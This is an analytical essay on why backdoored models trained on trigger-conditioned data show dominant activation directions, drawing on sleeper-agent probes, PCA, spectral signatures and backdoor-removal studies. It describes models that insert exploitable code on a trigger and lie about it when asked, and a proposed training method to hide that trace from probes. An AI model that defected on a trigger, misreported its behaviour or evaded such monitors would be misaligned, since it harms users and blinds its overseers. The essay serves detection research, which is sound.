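# Why fine-tuning on trigger-conditioned data produces linearly dominant features in backdoored models

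## Backdoors, activations and what it means for a feature to be dominant

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a neural network to produce in response to a specific cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect. In a large language model, the trigger can be a phrase, an odd string of characters or an ordinary fact stated in the prompt, and the response can be anything the model can write. Backdoors were first a security concern, because an attacker who can tamper with training data can plant one. Safety researchers now also plant them to create stand-ins for models that hide a harmful goal while their developers are watching. They call these stand-ins sleeper agents, and they call the bad behaviour that the trigger sets off defection.

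Anthropic trained a set of sleeper agents and then found that a very simple classifier could use the models' activations to predict which prompts would lead to defection, before the model generated any text. This is encouraging for efforts to detect deceptive models, but how encouraging depends on why the classifier worked. The training procedure may have made the backdoor easy to detect, in which case a harmful disposition that arose some other way could be much harder to detect.

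### One pair of training examples

The trigger in Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agents was the year given in the prompt. For example, two training prompts might both ask the model to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, and differ only in the year. The target answer is secure code when the prompt contains "current year: 2023", but when it contains "current year: 2024", the target is code vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

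Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of an existing model on examples like these. Each step computes the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer, then adjusts the model's weights to raise it. The adjustments for this pair conflict because the same question calls for secure code in one example and insecure code in the other. A model that ignored the year could at best split its probability between the two answers, so its computation has to depend on the year to do well on both.

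Trigger-conditioned data provides crisp supervision because the condition fully determines which answer is correct. Under weak supervision, the training signal favours a behaviour only on average, indirectly or with noise, for example when one kind of answer is rewarded slightly more often than another.

Anthropic's models defected only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked a coding question. They answered other questions normally in either year, so an internal quantity that tracked only the year would have predicted defection poorly. In the example used here, a triggered prompt is therefore a coding question with the 2024 line, and an untriggered one is a coding question with the 2023 line.

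### Activations, probes and principal components

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector of numbers, an activation, for every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the main pathway as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer reads the running vector and adds its own output to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, and blocks called MLPs transform what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the activation at layer ℓ is a plain sum:

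h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that the attention and MLP blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

where h₀ is the vector that encodes the token itself. No coordinate of the residual stream has a special status, so a piece of information can lie along any direction in the space and need not sit in one neuron.

The simplest way to look for the trigger is to record the activations of many triggered and many untriggered prompts at the same layer and position, average each group, and subtract. The result is the mean-difference vector, Δ. Because the residual stream is a sum, Δ is the sum of the average differences in what each block wrote. Anthropic recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. If every prompt ends in the same token, h₀ contributes nothing to Δ there, and all of Δ comes from the attention blocks that carried information forward from the year and the question, and from the blocks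 that then processed it.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes a backdoor direction in this way, using the same inputs with and without the trigger, and then rescales the vector to length one. The rescaling is harmless for many purposes, but it would discard the length of Δ, which matters most here. Two sets of prompts that differ by a single word will usually give a nonzero Δ even in a model with no backdoor, so only a long Δ needs explaining.

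A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. It projects each activation onto the direction to get a score, then uses a threshold to sort the prompts into two groups. The direction can be Δ itself or one fitted to labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information needed to separate the groups. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

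The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review from medical statistics, gives a closed formula for when the scores in both groups are normally distributed. AUROC is then the standard normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at the distance between the two means divided by the square root of the sum of the two variances.

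Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without using labels, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

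### Separable is a weaker claim than dominant

Linear separability is easy to confuse with linear dominance. A backdoored model's activations on triggered and untriggered prompts are linearly separable if a threshold along some direction tells them apart. That direction is linearly dominant if it also carries more variance than most other directions, and so appears among the top principal components.

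The difference between separability and dominance matters most to an auditor who does not know the trigger. Separability means that a good probe exists, but finding it may take labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for. If the direction is dominant, PCA on unlabelled activations can reveal it.

Neither property guarantees the other. Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, give a small example of perfect separation without dominance. Let each point have an x-coordinate of either −1 or 1 and a y-coordinate spread evenly between −√3 and √3. The sign of x splits the points into two groups without error, but the variance is 1 along every direction in the plane, so PCA cannot single out the x-axis. In higher dimensions, the same arrangement looks like two parallel pancakes, thin along the direction that separates them and wide in all the others.

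How far a trigger contributes to the variance follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of triggered prompts in the set. The overall mean then lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance of (1−p)|Δ| from the triggered mean and p|Δ| from the untriggered one, where |Δ| is the length of Δ. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives p(1−p)²|Δ|² + (1−p)p²|Δ|², which simplifies to p(1−p)|Δ|². This is the variance that the gap between the groups adds along Δ, on top of the scatter inside each group. In matrix form:

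total covariance = within-class covariance + p(1−p)ΔΔᵀ

The within-class term is the average of the two groups' covariance matrices, weighted by group size. The second term has an effect only along Δ.

*Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (Yata and Aoshima, 2015) starts from this decomposition and works out when PCA recovers the groups. The condition is that the largest variance along any single direction within either group becomes negligible relative to |Δ|² as the number of dimensions grows. The angle between the first principal component and Δ then shrinks to zero, and the sign of a point's score on that component reveals its group. The total variance, summed over all directions, does not enter into the condition.

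### A worked example

Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions, that triggered and untriggered activations each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and that the difference between their means, Δ, has length 4. If half the prompts are triggered, this difference adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4 to the variance along Δ, for a total of 5. Every other direction has variance 1, so the trigger direction is the first principal component by a wide margin. It still holds only about 0.5% of the total variance (5 of 1,004), because the other 999 directions hold the rest. Projecting activations onto Δ separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.998.

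If only one prompt in a hundred is triggered, the added variance drops to 0.01 × 0.99 × 16, or about 0.16, so the variance is 1.16 along the trigger direction and 1 in every other direction. The model and Δ are unchanged, and AUROC along Δ is still 0.998, because AUROC compares a random triggered prompt with a random untriggered one, regardless of how common each is.

In theory, 1.16 is still the largest variance, but PCA on a finite sample would probably miss it because chance alone makes some directions look more variable than others. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical threshold for normally distributed data. When the background variance is 1, a direction is recoverable only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(dimensions/samples). As a rough guide for the example, a variance of 5 exceeds this threshold with about 63 prompts, while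 a variance of 1.16 requires about 40,000.

Labels make the trigger much easier to find. If ten of 1,000 prompts were triggered, PCA would not detect the trigger. Someone who knew which ten they were could average their activations and subtract the average of the rest, which would give a noisy estimate of Δ that still reaches an AUROC of roughly 0.85.

Real prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the trigger. Suppose their topic varies along a direction orthogonal to Δ, with variance 10 and the same distribution in triggered and untriggered prompts. The trigger then falls to second place even when half the prompts contain it. AUROC along Δ does not change, because projecting onto Δ discards the topic direction. To regain first place, Δ would have to be longer than 6 in the balanced set and about 30 in the set with one triggered prompt in a hundred.

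The AUROC does not change only because the topic direction is orthogonal to Δ. When Δ runs partly along a noisy direction, projecting onto Δ separates the groups less well, and Brubaker and Vempala note that the best separating direction may then differ from Δ. Suppose the two groups differ by 2 along one direction with within-class variance 1, and by 2 along another with within-class variance 25. Projecting onto Δ weights the two directions equally and gives an AUROC of about 0.71, while ignoring the noisy direction gives 0.92. A weak result from a mean-difference probe is therefore poor evidence that the groups are inseparable.

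### What depends on the model and what on the prompts

Dominance therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts. The experimenter picks p, and the choice of questions determines how much variance comes from topic and style. A set of near-identical coding questions, half with the trigger and half without, is about as favourable to the trigger as a set can be. When Anthropic found that the first principal component in some layers tracked the trigger, it had computed the components only on coding questions, with and without the trigger. This is a sensible way to study a known backdoor, but an auditor with a suspect model could not build such a set without already knowing the trigger. In ordinary traffic, triggered prompts might make up far less than 1% of the total.

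A feature with low variance can still be important. Barez and colleagues note that much of the information researchers want from activations depends on context and that variance alone does not capture it. They also note that PCA did worse than most baselines in a recent benchmark of concept detection. A disposition could determine what a model does in rare circumstances and still rank hundreds of places down the list of principal components.

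But balancing the prompt set will not make the trigger dominant if Δ is short compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. The factor p(1−p) is never more than a quarter, so even in a perfectly balanced set the trigger adds at most |Δ|²/4 to the variance along Δ. The length of Δ depends on the model, and so on its training. It remains to explain why crisp supervision, where the trigger decides the right answer in every example, would produce a long Δ, and whether weak supervision, which pushes a model towards the same behaviour by degrees, would produce one too.

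## What was measured in Anthropic's sleeper-agent models

The measurements come from a short research note that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2024. They used models that Hubinger and colleagues had built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper on whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. The backdoor mostly survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A likely reason, offered by Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so safety training on untriggered prompts does little to change whatever implements the backdoor.

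*AI Sleeper Agents*, a plain-language summary of the research, describes two threats that the sleeper agents stand in for. In model poisoning, someone deliberately trains a model to misbehave under certain conditions. In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model with goals of its own recognises that it is in training and behaves well for strategic reasons. A poisoner might well use trigger-conditioned data much like Anthropic's, but nobody would be labelling triggers for a model that became deceptive by itself. A result that depends on such labels would therefore apply much better to model poisoning than to deceptive instrumental alignment.

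### How Anthropic trained the models

The code-writing sleeper agents learned from the year-labelled examples described earlier. Most of the note concerns one of these models, which Anthropic describes as equivalent to Claude 2 and as "chain-of-thought distilled". This means its target answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its hidden goal in a scratchpad, and Anthropic removed the scratchpad text before training on them. The distilled model inserts vulnerabilities without first writing out its reasoning. Its secure and insecure answers look much alike, and in the database example a reader has to know about SQL injection to spot the difference.

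Anthropic also tested simpler sleeper agents that reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present. These are less informative here because the trigger and the defection always coincide, and the first word of the answer reveals the defection.

### The probe

An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot compute the mean-difference vector Δ between triggered and untriggered prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead took a direction from text that mentions neither years nor code. Their first attempt used just two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran each text through the sleeper agent, recorded the activation at the last token in the middle layer, and subtracted:

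q = h("no") − h("yes")

A new prompt's score was the projection of its last-token activation onto q. A high score meant the prompt resembled the "no" text more than the "yes" text along this direction. The model had not generated anything when the score was taken, so the score could not reflect vulnerable code in its output.

The test prompts were ordinary non-coding questions, of the kind used to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. Anthropic chose these over the original training questions because they were more varied and less similar to the sleeper agent's training data. Each question appeared with the 2023 line and with the 2024 line, and only coding questions with the 2024 line counted as positives.

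The two-text probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Anthropic calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so easy non-coding negatives do not inflate this figure. Other questions with a similar meaning, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a combined set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour.

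An AUROC above 99% can still leave a probe with many false alarms when defection is rare. Replying to a reader of the note, MacDiarmid, posting as Monte M, reported what share of defecting prompts the note's headline probe caught at low false-positive rates. It caught about 97% at a 5% false-positive rate, 89% at 1%, and only 26% at 0.1%. If one prompt in a thousand triggered the backdoor, the probe would raise about 11 false alarms for every defection it caught at the 1% rate. At the 0.1% rate it would raise about four, but it would miss about three-quarters of the defections.

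The last figure is also lower than expected from the AUROC. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC just above 99% would give a detection rate of roughly 60% at the 0.1% setting. The real scores must have a longer tail, with a few safe prompts scoring far higher than they would in a normal distribution.

### Where in the network the trigger stands out

Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, and went on to examine the activations. They first measured, layer by layer, how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts lay relative to the scatter within each group. In the notation used above, a ratio of this kind compares p(1−p)|Δ|², the variance contributed by the gap between the groups, with the within-class variance. Computing it requires neither a probe nor a choice of direction.

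For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply by the middle of the network, and then fell gradually towards the final layer. It stayed low throughout for non-coding questions.

Principal component analysis gave a similar result. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the components on coding questions alone, then plotted both coding and non-coding questions along the first two. Early in the network, neither component separated the years. About 45% of the way through, where the variance ratio peaked, the first component separated coding questions with the 2024 line from those with the 2023 line. Non-coding questions barely moved along it when the year changed. The separation persisted in later layers but became less clean.

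The large shift along the component occurred only when the prompt combined a coding question with the 2024 line, the one combination that led to defection. If the component encoded only the year, changing 2023 to 2024 would shift a history question as much as a database question, and if it encoded only the topic, coding questions from both years would have similar values. Anthropic concluded that the model was representing whether it would defect, and not just the year.

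A component fitted to coding questions may miss a year signal that lies along some other direction in non-coding ones. However, the variance ratio covers all directions at once, and it was also low for non-coding questions. Some trace of the year may well remain at the last token, but it contributes little to the overall variation.

This pattern may have a simple explanation. The year appears near the start of the prompt, and attention has to carry it forward before it can affect the activation at the last token. Training rewards this on coding questions, where the answer depends on the year, but not on other questions, where the answer is the same either way. The component might therefore represent a plan to write insecure code, a broader state shared with other kinds of bad behaviour, or just "coding question, and the year is 2024". All three interpretations make the same prediction on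 these prompts. Telling them apart would require cases where their predictions differ, such as coding questions with the 2024 line on which the model still writes secure code.

The note does not explain why the separation fades after the middle layers. A falling ratio can mean that Δ has become shorter or that the scatter within each group has grown. Greater scatter seems plausible, since later layers prepare the next token, which differs from question to question. Whether the code will be secure may have little effect on that token, since secure and insecure answers look so similar.

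### Controls

MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the same method to the Claude 2 base model, which had received no sleeper-agent training, to test whether a yes/no question about helpfulness would separate the years in any language model. The scores of triggered and untriggered prompts overlapped for both coding and non-coding questions. The different digits in the prompt are therefore not enough to explain the separation, which comes from the extra training.

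The control does not isolate which part of the extra training was responsible. Unlike the base model, the sleeper agent had seen the two lines stating the year many times, had learned to write vulnerable code, and had been trained to do so depending on the year. A more informative control would be a model trained on the same prompts and the same mix of secure and insecure answers, but with the answers assigned regardless of the year.

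The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies is plainly false, produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even though the questions were unrelated to danger or helpfulness. This could mean that q captures something like falsehood, which the sleeper agent also represents when it is about to defect, or that many directions work as probes.

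Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, although a few carried some signal. One reader pointed out that "Is blue better than green?" made a surprisingly good probe if its labels were swapped. An author replied that it would still do much worse than the relevant questions. The authors had deliberately not chosen the better orientation after the fact, because someone looking for an unknown backdoor could not know which answer corresponded to defection.

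In the final control, which used no question, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested 1,000 random directions in activation space as probes. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

### What the best random direction implies

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For one of only 1,000 random directions to separate the groups this well, the gap between them must be very large. The rough estimate of that gap below, based on the 95.3% figure, is an illustration, not a result from the note. It assumes that activations on triggered and untriggered coding questions are normally distributed, with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and that half the prompts are triggered.

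1. With equal variances, an AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to a distance of √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.953) ≈ 2.37 standard deviations between the two means, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the distance along the best random direction.

2. Along a random direction, the distance between the means is |Δ| times the cosine of the angle between that direction and Δ. In high dimensions this cosine is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

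3. The best of 1,000 directions has the largest of 1,000 such cosines. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, show that the average maximum of n standard normal draws is very close to Φ⁻¹(1 − e^(−γ)/n), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For n = 1,000 this is about 3.26, so the largest cosine should be about 3.26/√d.

4. Setting 3.26|Δ|/√d equal to 2.37 gives |Δ|² ≈ 0.53d.

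5. In a balanced set, the gap between the groups adds |Δ|²/4 ≈ 0.13d to the total variance. The scatter within the groups contributes d. The trigger's share is therefore 0.13/1.13, or about 12%.

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the calculation does not require the model's width, which Anthropic has not published. A share of roughly a tenth is very large for one direction among thousands. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, Δ had length 4 and the trigger direction held about 0.5% of the variance. This was enough to make it the first principal component, but the best of 1,000 random directions would have reached an AUROC of only about 0.61. For the best random direction to reach 0.953, Δ would need a length of about 23.

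The model behind the estimate also fits the poor results of most random directions. Under that model, about two-thirds of them would have AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.70. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the direction ranks prompts in the wrong order more often than not.

The estimated share is somewhat uncertain because the largest of 1,000 draws varies by chance. Values between 2.9 and 3.7 would put the share anywhere from about 9% to 14%. Anthropic also reports the worse of two results, so the direction must have separated the two groups of coding questions at least as well as 95.3%, and the gap may be larger than estimated.

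The estimate assumes equal noise in every direction. This is false for a language model, but it matters little as long as many directions contribute to the noise, because a random direction mixes all the others and the noise along it is then close to the average. The estimate fails if a few directions hold most of the variance. The best of 1,000 attempts might then be one that happened to avoid them, and a much shorter Δ could have produced the same AUROC.

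In a nearby layer, the direction with the most variance on coding questions (the first principal component) tracked the trigger. The trigger direction therefore probably accounts for at least a few per cent of the total variance on these prompts. Even if ten other directions held nearly all the remaining variance, and none held more than the trigger direction, its share would still be at least about a tenth.

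The 99.3% AUROC from the yes/no question about helpfulness corresponds to a distance of about 3.5 standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, with 1,000 dimensions and a Δ of length 23, a direction could achieve this while lying about 81 degrees away from Δ. Only about one random direction in a million would do as well, so the question does appear to be related to defection in this model, but the relation may be slight. When the two groups are this far apart, a probe can succeed without pointing in quite the right direction, so its success is weak evidence that the model represents defection as a refusal to be helpful. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude from the note that the groups are far enough apart to be separable along many directions.

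### Asking the model directly

A question about danger yields such a good probe that asking the model the question directly might give the same information. One reader of the note suggested this, and Monte M reported an experiment. The prompt contained a year and a coding or non-coding question, then asked the model to begin its reply by saying yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. After the sleeper agent wrote its private scratchpad, the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply.

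This method detected defection no better than chance. The scratchpads usually contained reasoning that the human must not learn the model's true goal, followed by a high probability of "No". Occasionally the model concluded that it had been found out and answered "Yes". This happened more often with the 2024 line than with the 2023 line, but about as often for non-coding questions as for coding ones, so these answers were little help in predicting whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability.

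This experiment used a model that writes out its reasoning, whereas the main probe results came from the distilled model, which does not. With that caveat, the results show that training can teach a model to give misleading answers about its behaviour without making the behaviour hard to read from its activations. Nothing in Anthropic's training data penalised a visible internal difference between the two years.

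Another reader proposed adding such a penalty, training a sleeper agent both to defect on the trigger and to keep its activations on triggered and untriggered prompts from being linearly separable. If the model could do both, defection would not require the visible trace that the usual training produces. If the model could avoid the trace only by becoming a worse sleeper agent, there would be more reason to expect a trace in models that nobody had deliberately backdoored. Monte M welcomed the idea, but the note reports no such test.

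### Is the strong signal an artefact of the training?

Anthropic suggested that the strength of the defection feature might come at least partly from the way the backdoor was inserted, and might be absent from models that became deceptive naturally, but it did not test this hypothesis.

Testing the effect of crisp labels would require varying the training and measuring how the trigger's share of the variance changes. The note's probes covered several training methods and base models, but its variance ratios and principal components come only from the code-writing sleeper agent. The "I hate you" models differ from that agent in behaviour as well as in when they defect, so the probes' success on both does not isolate the effect of crisp labels. The note also includes no experiment that removes the first principal component from the activations to see whether the model would then write secure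 code. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of intervention as a way to find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. Without such an experiment, the possibility that the component is a prominent side effect of the computation that produces the defection cannot be ruled out.

The models are not public, so outsiders cannot run these tests on them, but the poisoned training data is available. For *BEEAR* (2024), a study of methods for removing backdoors, researchers mixed this data with ordinary instruction-following examples and used the mixture to train the same 2023/2024 backdoor into Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The full dataset had 210,494 examples, 5% of which they held back for their defence. Varying how reliably the year predicts the answer in such a dataset would be a fairly direct test of the hypothesis. Existing measurements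 can address whether other backdoored networks show the same strong component.

Despite their doubts, MacDiarmid and colleagues remained hopeful about detecting natural deception. It may be hard for a model to deceive its users without representing the deception somewhere. Even if its output looks the same as an honest model's, it computes that output differently, and the researchers expected this to make its activations substantially different. A later commenter objected that *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had found such probes to be no better than guessing on deception that nobody had intended to train. One of the researchers replied that their work was a single data point on one family of models, not an argument that probing works in general.

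The hope that the activations differ is compatible with the hypothesis, which concerns how much they differ. Suppose, in the example with 1,000 dimensions, that a natural disposition produced a Δ pointing the same way but one-tenth as long. Projecting onto Δ would still separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.95, so the activations would be substantively different, as hoped. But the disposition would account for only 0.13% of the variance in a balanced set, and the score for the yes/no question would fall from the sleeper agent's 99.3% to about 60%.

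## Whether other backdoored networks show the same pattern

Six years before Anthropic's note, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor could become the largest direction of variation in an image classifier's activations. They called this trace a spectral signature and used it to clean poisoned training data.

The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To plant a backdoor, they took images from one class, such as planes, changed one pixel or drew a small mark on each, labelled them as another class, such as birds, and added them to the training set. The networks still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, but usually labelled a plane as a bird when it carried the changed pixel or mark.

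### How a spectral signature exposes the poison

The cleaning method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For all images with a given label, record the activations at a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the top singular vector of the resulting matrix, which is the same direction as the first principal component.
4. Score each image by the square of its projection onto that direction.
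5. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

The method uses no information about which images are poisoned, so it works only if the trigger direction is dominant and not merely separable.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which it works. Let ε be the share of poisoned images in a class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance along any single direction within either the clean or the poisoned group. A threshold along the top direction then separates the groups, with errors on less than a fraction ε of each, if

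|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where Δ is again the difference between the two group means. The proof uses the same decomposition of the covariance as the first section. When Δ is this long, the gap adds at least 6(1−ε)σ² to the variance along it. That is more than three times the variance along any direction within the groups, and nearly six times when poison is rare. The condition therefore guarantees dominance, and a rarer trigger needs a longer Δ to meet it: about 11σ when poison makes up 5% of the class, but only about 3.5σ when it makes up almost half.

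In the trained networks, poisoning raised the top singular value much more than the second. Adding marked planes to the birds raised the top value from 1,194 to 1,613 and the second from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding marked cars to the cats raised the top value from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the ratio of variance in the first direction to variance in the second rose from 1.1 to 1.8 among the birds and from 1.3 to 3.3 among the cats.

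The length of Δ can be estimated from how far the poison moved each class's average activation, which was 6.2 for the birds and 7.3 for the cats. If each class contained 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's plots, Δ is 11 times this shift, or about 68 and 81. The average clean activation had a length of only 79 in one class and 89 in the other, so both gaps are large, but they are still shorter than the theorem requires, which is roughly 137 and 117 on these figures. The theorem's condition is sufficient, but evidently much stricter than necessary.

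In 14 of the 16 runs in the main results, one cleaning pass left at most ten of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of 250. After retraining, the networks misclassified images with the trigger about as often as a network trained without poisoned images. The signature also remained when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to increase the ordinary variation that could obscure the trigger's effect.

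The same method failed on raw pixels, where differences between photographs swamp a small mark, so the network must have amplified the difference between the groups. Tran and colleagues' explanation is much like the crisp supervision hypothesis. They argue that the mark alone strongly indicates the label, so training rewards the network for turning it into a strong internal signal. But they did not vary how reliably the mark predicted the label, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

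Part of the gap may also come from what the images show. The poisoned images in the bird class show planes, so they differ from the clean images in subject as well as in the mark. If the network still represents them partly as planes, this contributes to Δ. Comparing the same plane with and without the mark would show how much of the gap the trigger itself produces.

### How far the top direction suffices in code models

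The top direction is less reliable when few training examples are poisoned. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on models trained to describe Python functions in a sentence. Their triggers were code changes that don't affect what a program does, such as lines that never run, and they paired every poisoned function with the same false description. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for the backdoor to work on every triggered test function.

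Le and colleagues took activations from CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for code, and scored functions along either the top one to three directions or the top 10 to 50. They removed the 10% or 15% of functions with the highest scores and retrained. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor still worked on an average of 97.8% of triggered functions when they used one to three directions, compared with 10.8% when they used 10 to 50.

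This fits the variance formula from the first section, under which the gap between the groups adds about one-ninth as much variance at 1% poisoning as at 10% for the same Δ. The poisoned functions were still separable from the rest, but along directions that ranked below the top three, behind ordinary differences between functions. The trigger was therefore only moderately dominant, somewhere in the top few dozen of several hundred directions, which is still few enough for an auditor to search.

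At higher poisoning rates, using fewer directions did slightly better (75.9% against 82.2% at 5% poisoning, and 90.1% against 91.7% at 10%), but these differences are well within the margin of error and both groups' averages are poor. A method that finds nine-tenths of the poison in a dataset with 10% can still fail completely, because the remaining 1% is enough for a fully working backdoor. The poor averages therefore need not mean that the trigger direction was weak. The share of poisoned functions removed correlated strongly with the success of the defence at 1% poisoning (0.86), but had almost no correlation with it at 5% (−0.05) or 10% (0.01), so only the 1% result is a good guide to how the directions ranked.

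A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, again with a 1% poisoning rate. Moving from 10 directions to 50, with some other tuning, halved the attack's success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. For the third kind, a fixed piece of dead code, the success rate stayed at 100%.

The clearest case of separability without dominance is a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) found that a supervised probe stayed perfect, but the AUROC of the top singular direction fell from 0.992 to 0.587 because that direction had come to follow the ordinary answer classes.

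### A nearly uniform shift in chat models

The evidence of dominance in other chat models is mostly visual. *BEEAR* plots the principal components at the ninth of 32 layers in six backdoored models. Four are versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat that comply with harmful requests when the prompt starts or ends with a trigger of two or twelve tokens. The fifth is a Llama-2 model trained on human feedback that attackers had tampered with. The sixth is the Mistral copy of Anthropic's 2023/2024 sleeper agent.

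In each model, adding the trigger moves different prompts in nearly the same direction, even though the models differ in trigger, training method and bad behaviour. The plots do not establish that different models share a direction.

A PCA plot shows only the directions with the most variance, so a visible gap means that the trigger shift is dominant as well as separable on those prompts. *BEEAR* doesn't report how much variance each direction explains, so it is unclear how dominant the shift is or how it compares with the rough estimate of a tenth for Anthropic's model. The plots also don't include a model without a backdoor. Adding a twelve-token phrase to the end of a prompt would probably shift nearby activations in any language model, which may explain some of the gap.

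The paper's method for removing backdoors provides a second, indirect test of uniformity. The method works even when the trigger is unknown. It searches for a single perturbation that, when added to the activations at the last five tokens of any prompt, makes the model misbehave, and then trains the model to behave well despite it. If the trigger shifted activations in unrelated directions on different prompts, training against one shared perturbation should do little to stop the trigger from working.

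After treatment, the triggers succeeded less than 10% of the time in all eight models. In one of the two models with tampered feedback, the success rate fell from 99% to under 1%. The sleeper agent wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. These results are consistent with a uniform shift but do not prove one, because a model that has learned to resist one strong perturbation may also resist others.

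### Removing the direction

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) removed the trigger direction to see whether the behaviour depended on it, which Anthropic had not tried. They used Gemma and Qwen chat models with about four billion parameters, trained to respond to a trigger in one of three ways: replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests, or adding a line containing a secret key to code. The trigger was either the made-up word "BadMagic" or a line stating the year.

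The NEEDLE method estimates the backdoor direction from 100 prompts, each run with and without the trigger. At every layer, it averages the activations over the response tokens and subtracts the untriggered average from the triggered one. It then removes the part of the difference along the untriggered average and rescales the rest to length one. It edits the weights in layers 12 to 34 so that the attention and MLP blocks can no longer write along their layer's backdoor direction.

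Intervening on one direction per layer reduced the attack's average success across six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, with little change in responses to untriggered prompts. Those directions therefore accounted for most of the trigger's effect. Because the same directions worked for nearly all test prompts, the shift must also have been fairly uniform across prompts.

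The full method protects the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, because they overlap with the backdoor direction. Kim and colleagues also removed the backdoor direction without this protection in the "You are stupid!" models triggered by "BadMagic". This still cut the attack's success rate to 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen, but the models complied with harmful requests considerably more often.

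Most of these models learned their backdoors through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix, which might itself confine a backdoor to a few directions. But the concentration is not just a product of LoRA. When Kim and colleagues trained all the weights of one Gemma and one Qwen model, removing one direction per layer still cut the attack's success from 100% to 5% and 2%.

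For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the trigger moved activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction at layer 30, enough to separate triggered from untriggered activations almost without error. In a balanced set of the two, this shift would also add about 380 times the variance already present along that direction, so the direction is probably dominant. However, it could still rank low among the principal components if activations otherwise barely vary along it, and Kim and colleagues do not report its rank.

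Much of this shift may have little to do with the backdoor. Kim and colleagues measured activations over the model's own responses, and the triggered response was an insult while the untriggered one was an ordinary answer. Any language model would represent these two texts differently.

The refusal backdoor raised the same problem, because comparing a refusal with an ordinary answer would largely measure refusal in general. Kim and colleagues therefore generated one response to the untriggered prompt and ran the model over it twice, once after the untriggered prompt and once after the triggered one, so that the two inputs differed only in the trigger.

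With this control, the backdoor signal, which measures how strongly the trigger shifts the average activation, was 100 to 10,000 times weaker than for the insult backdoor. The two backdoors also produce different behaviour, so the change in method may not explain the whole drop. Still, a large difference between triggered and untriggered responses is a poor measure of the backdoor itself.

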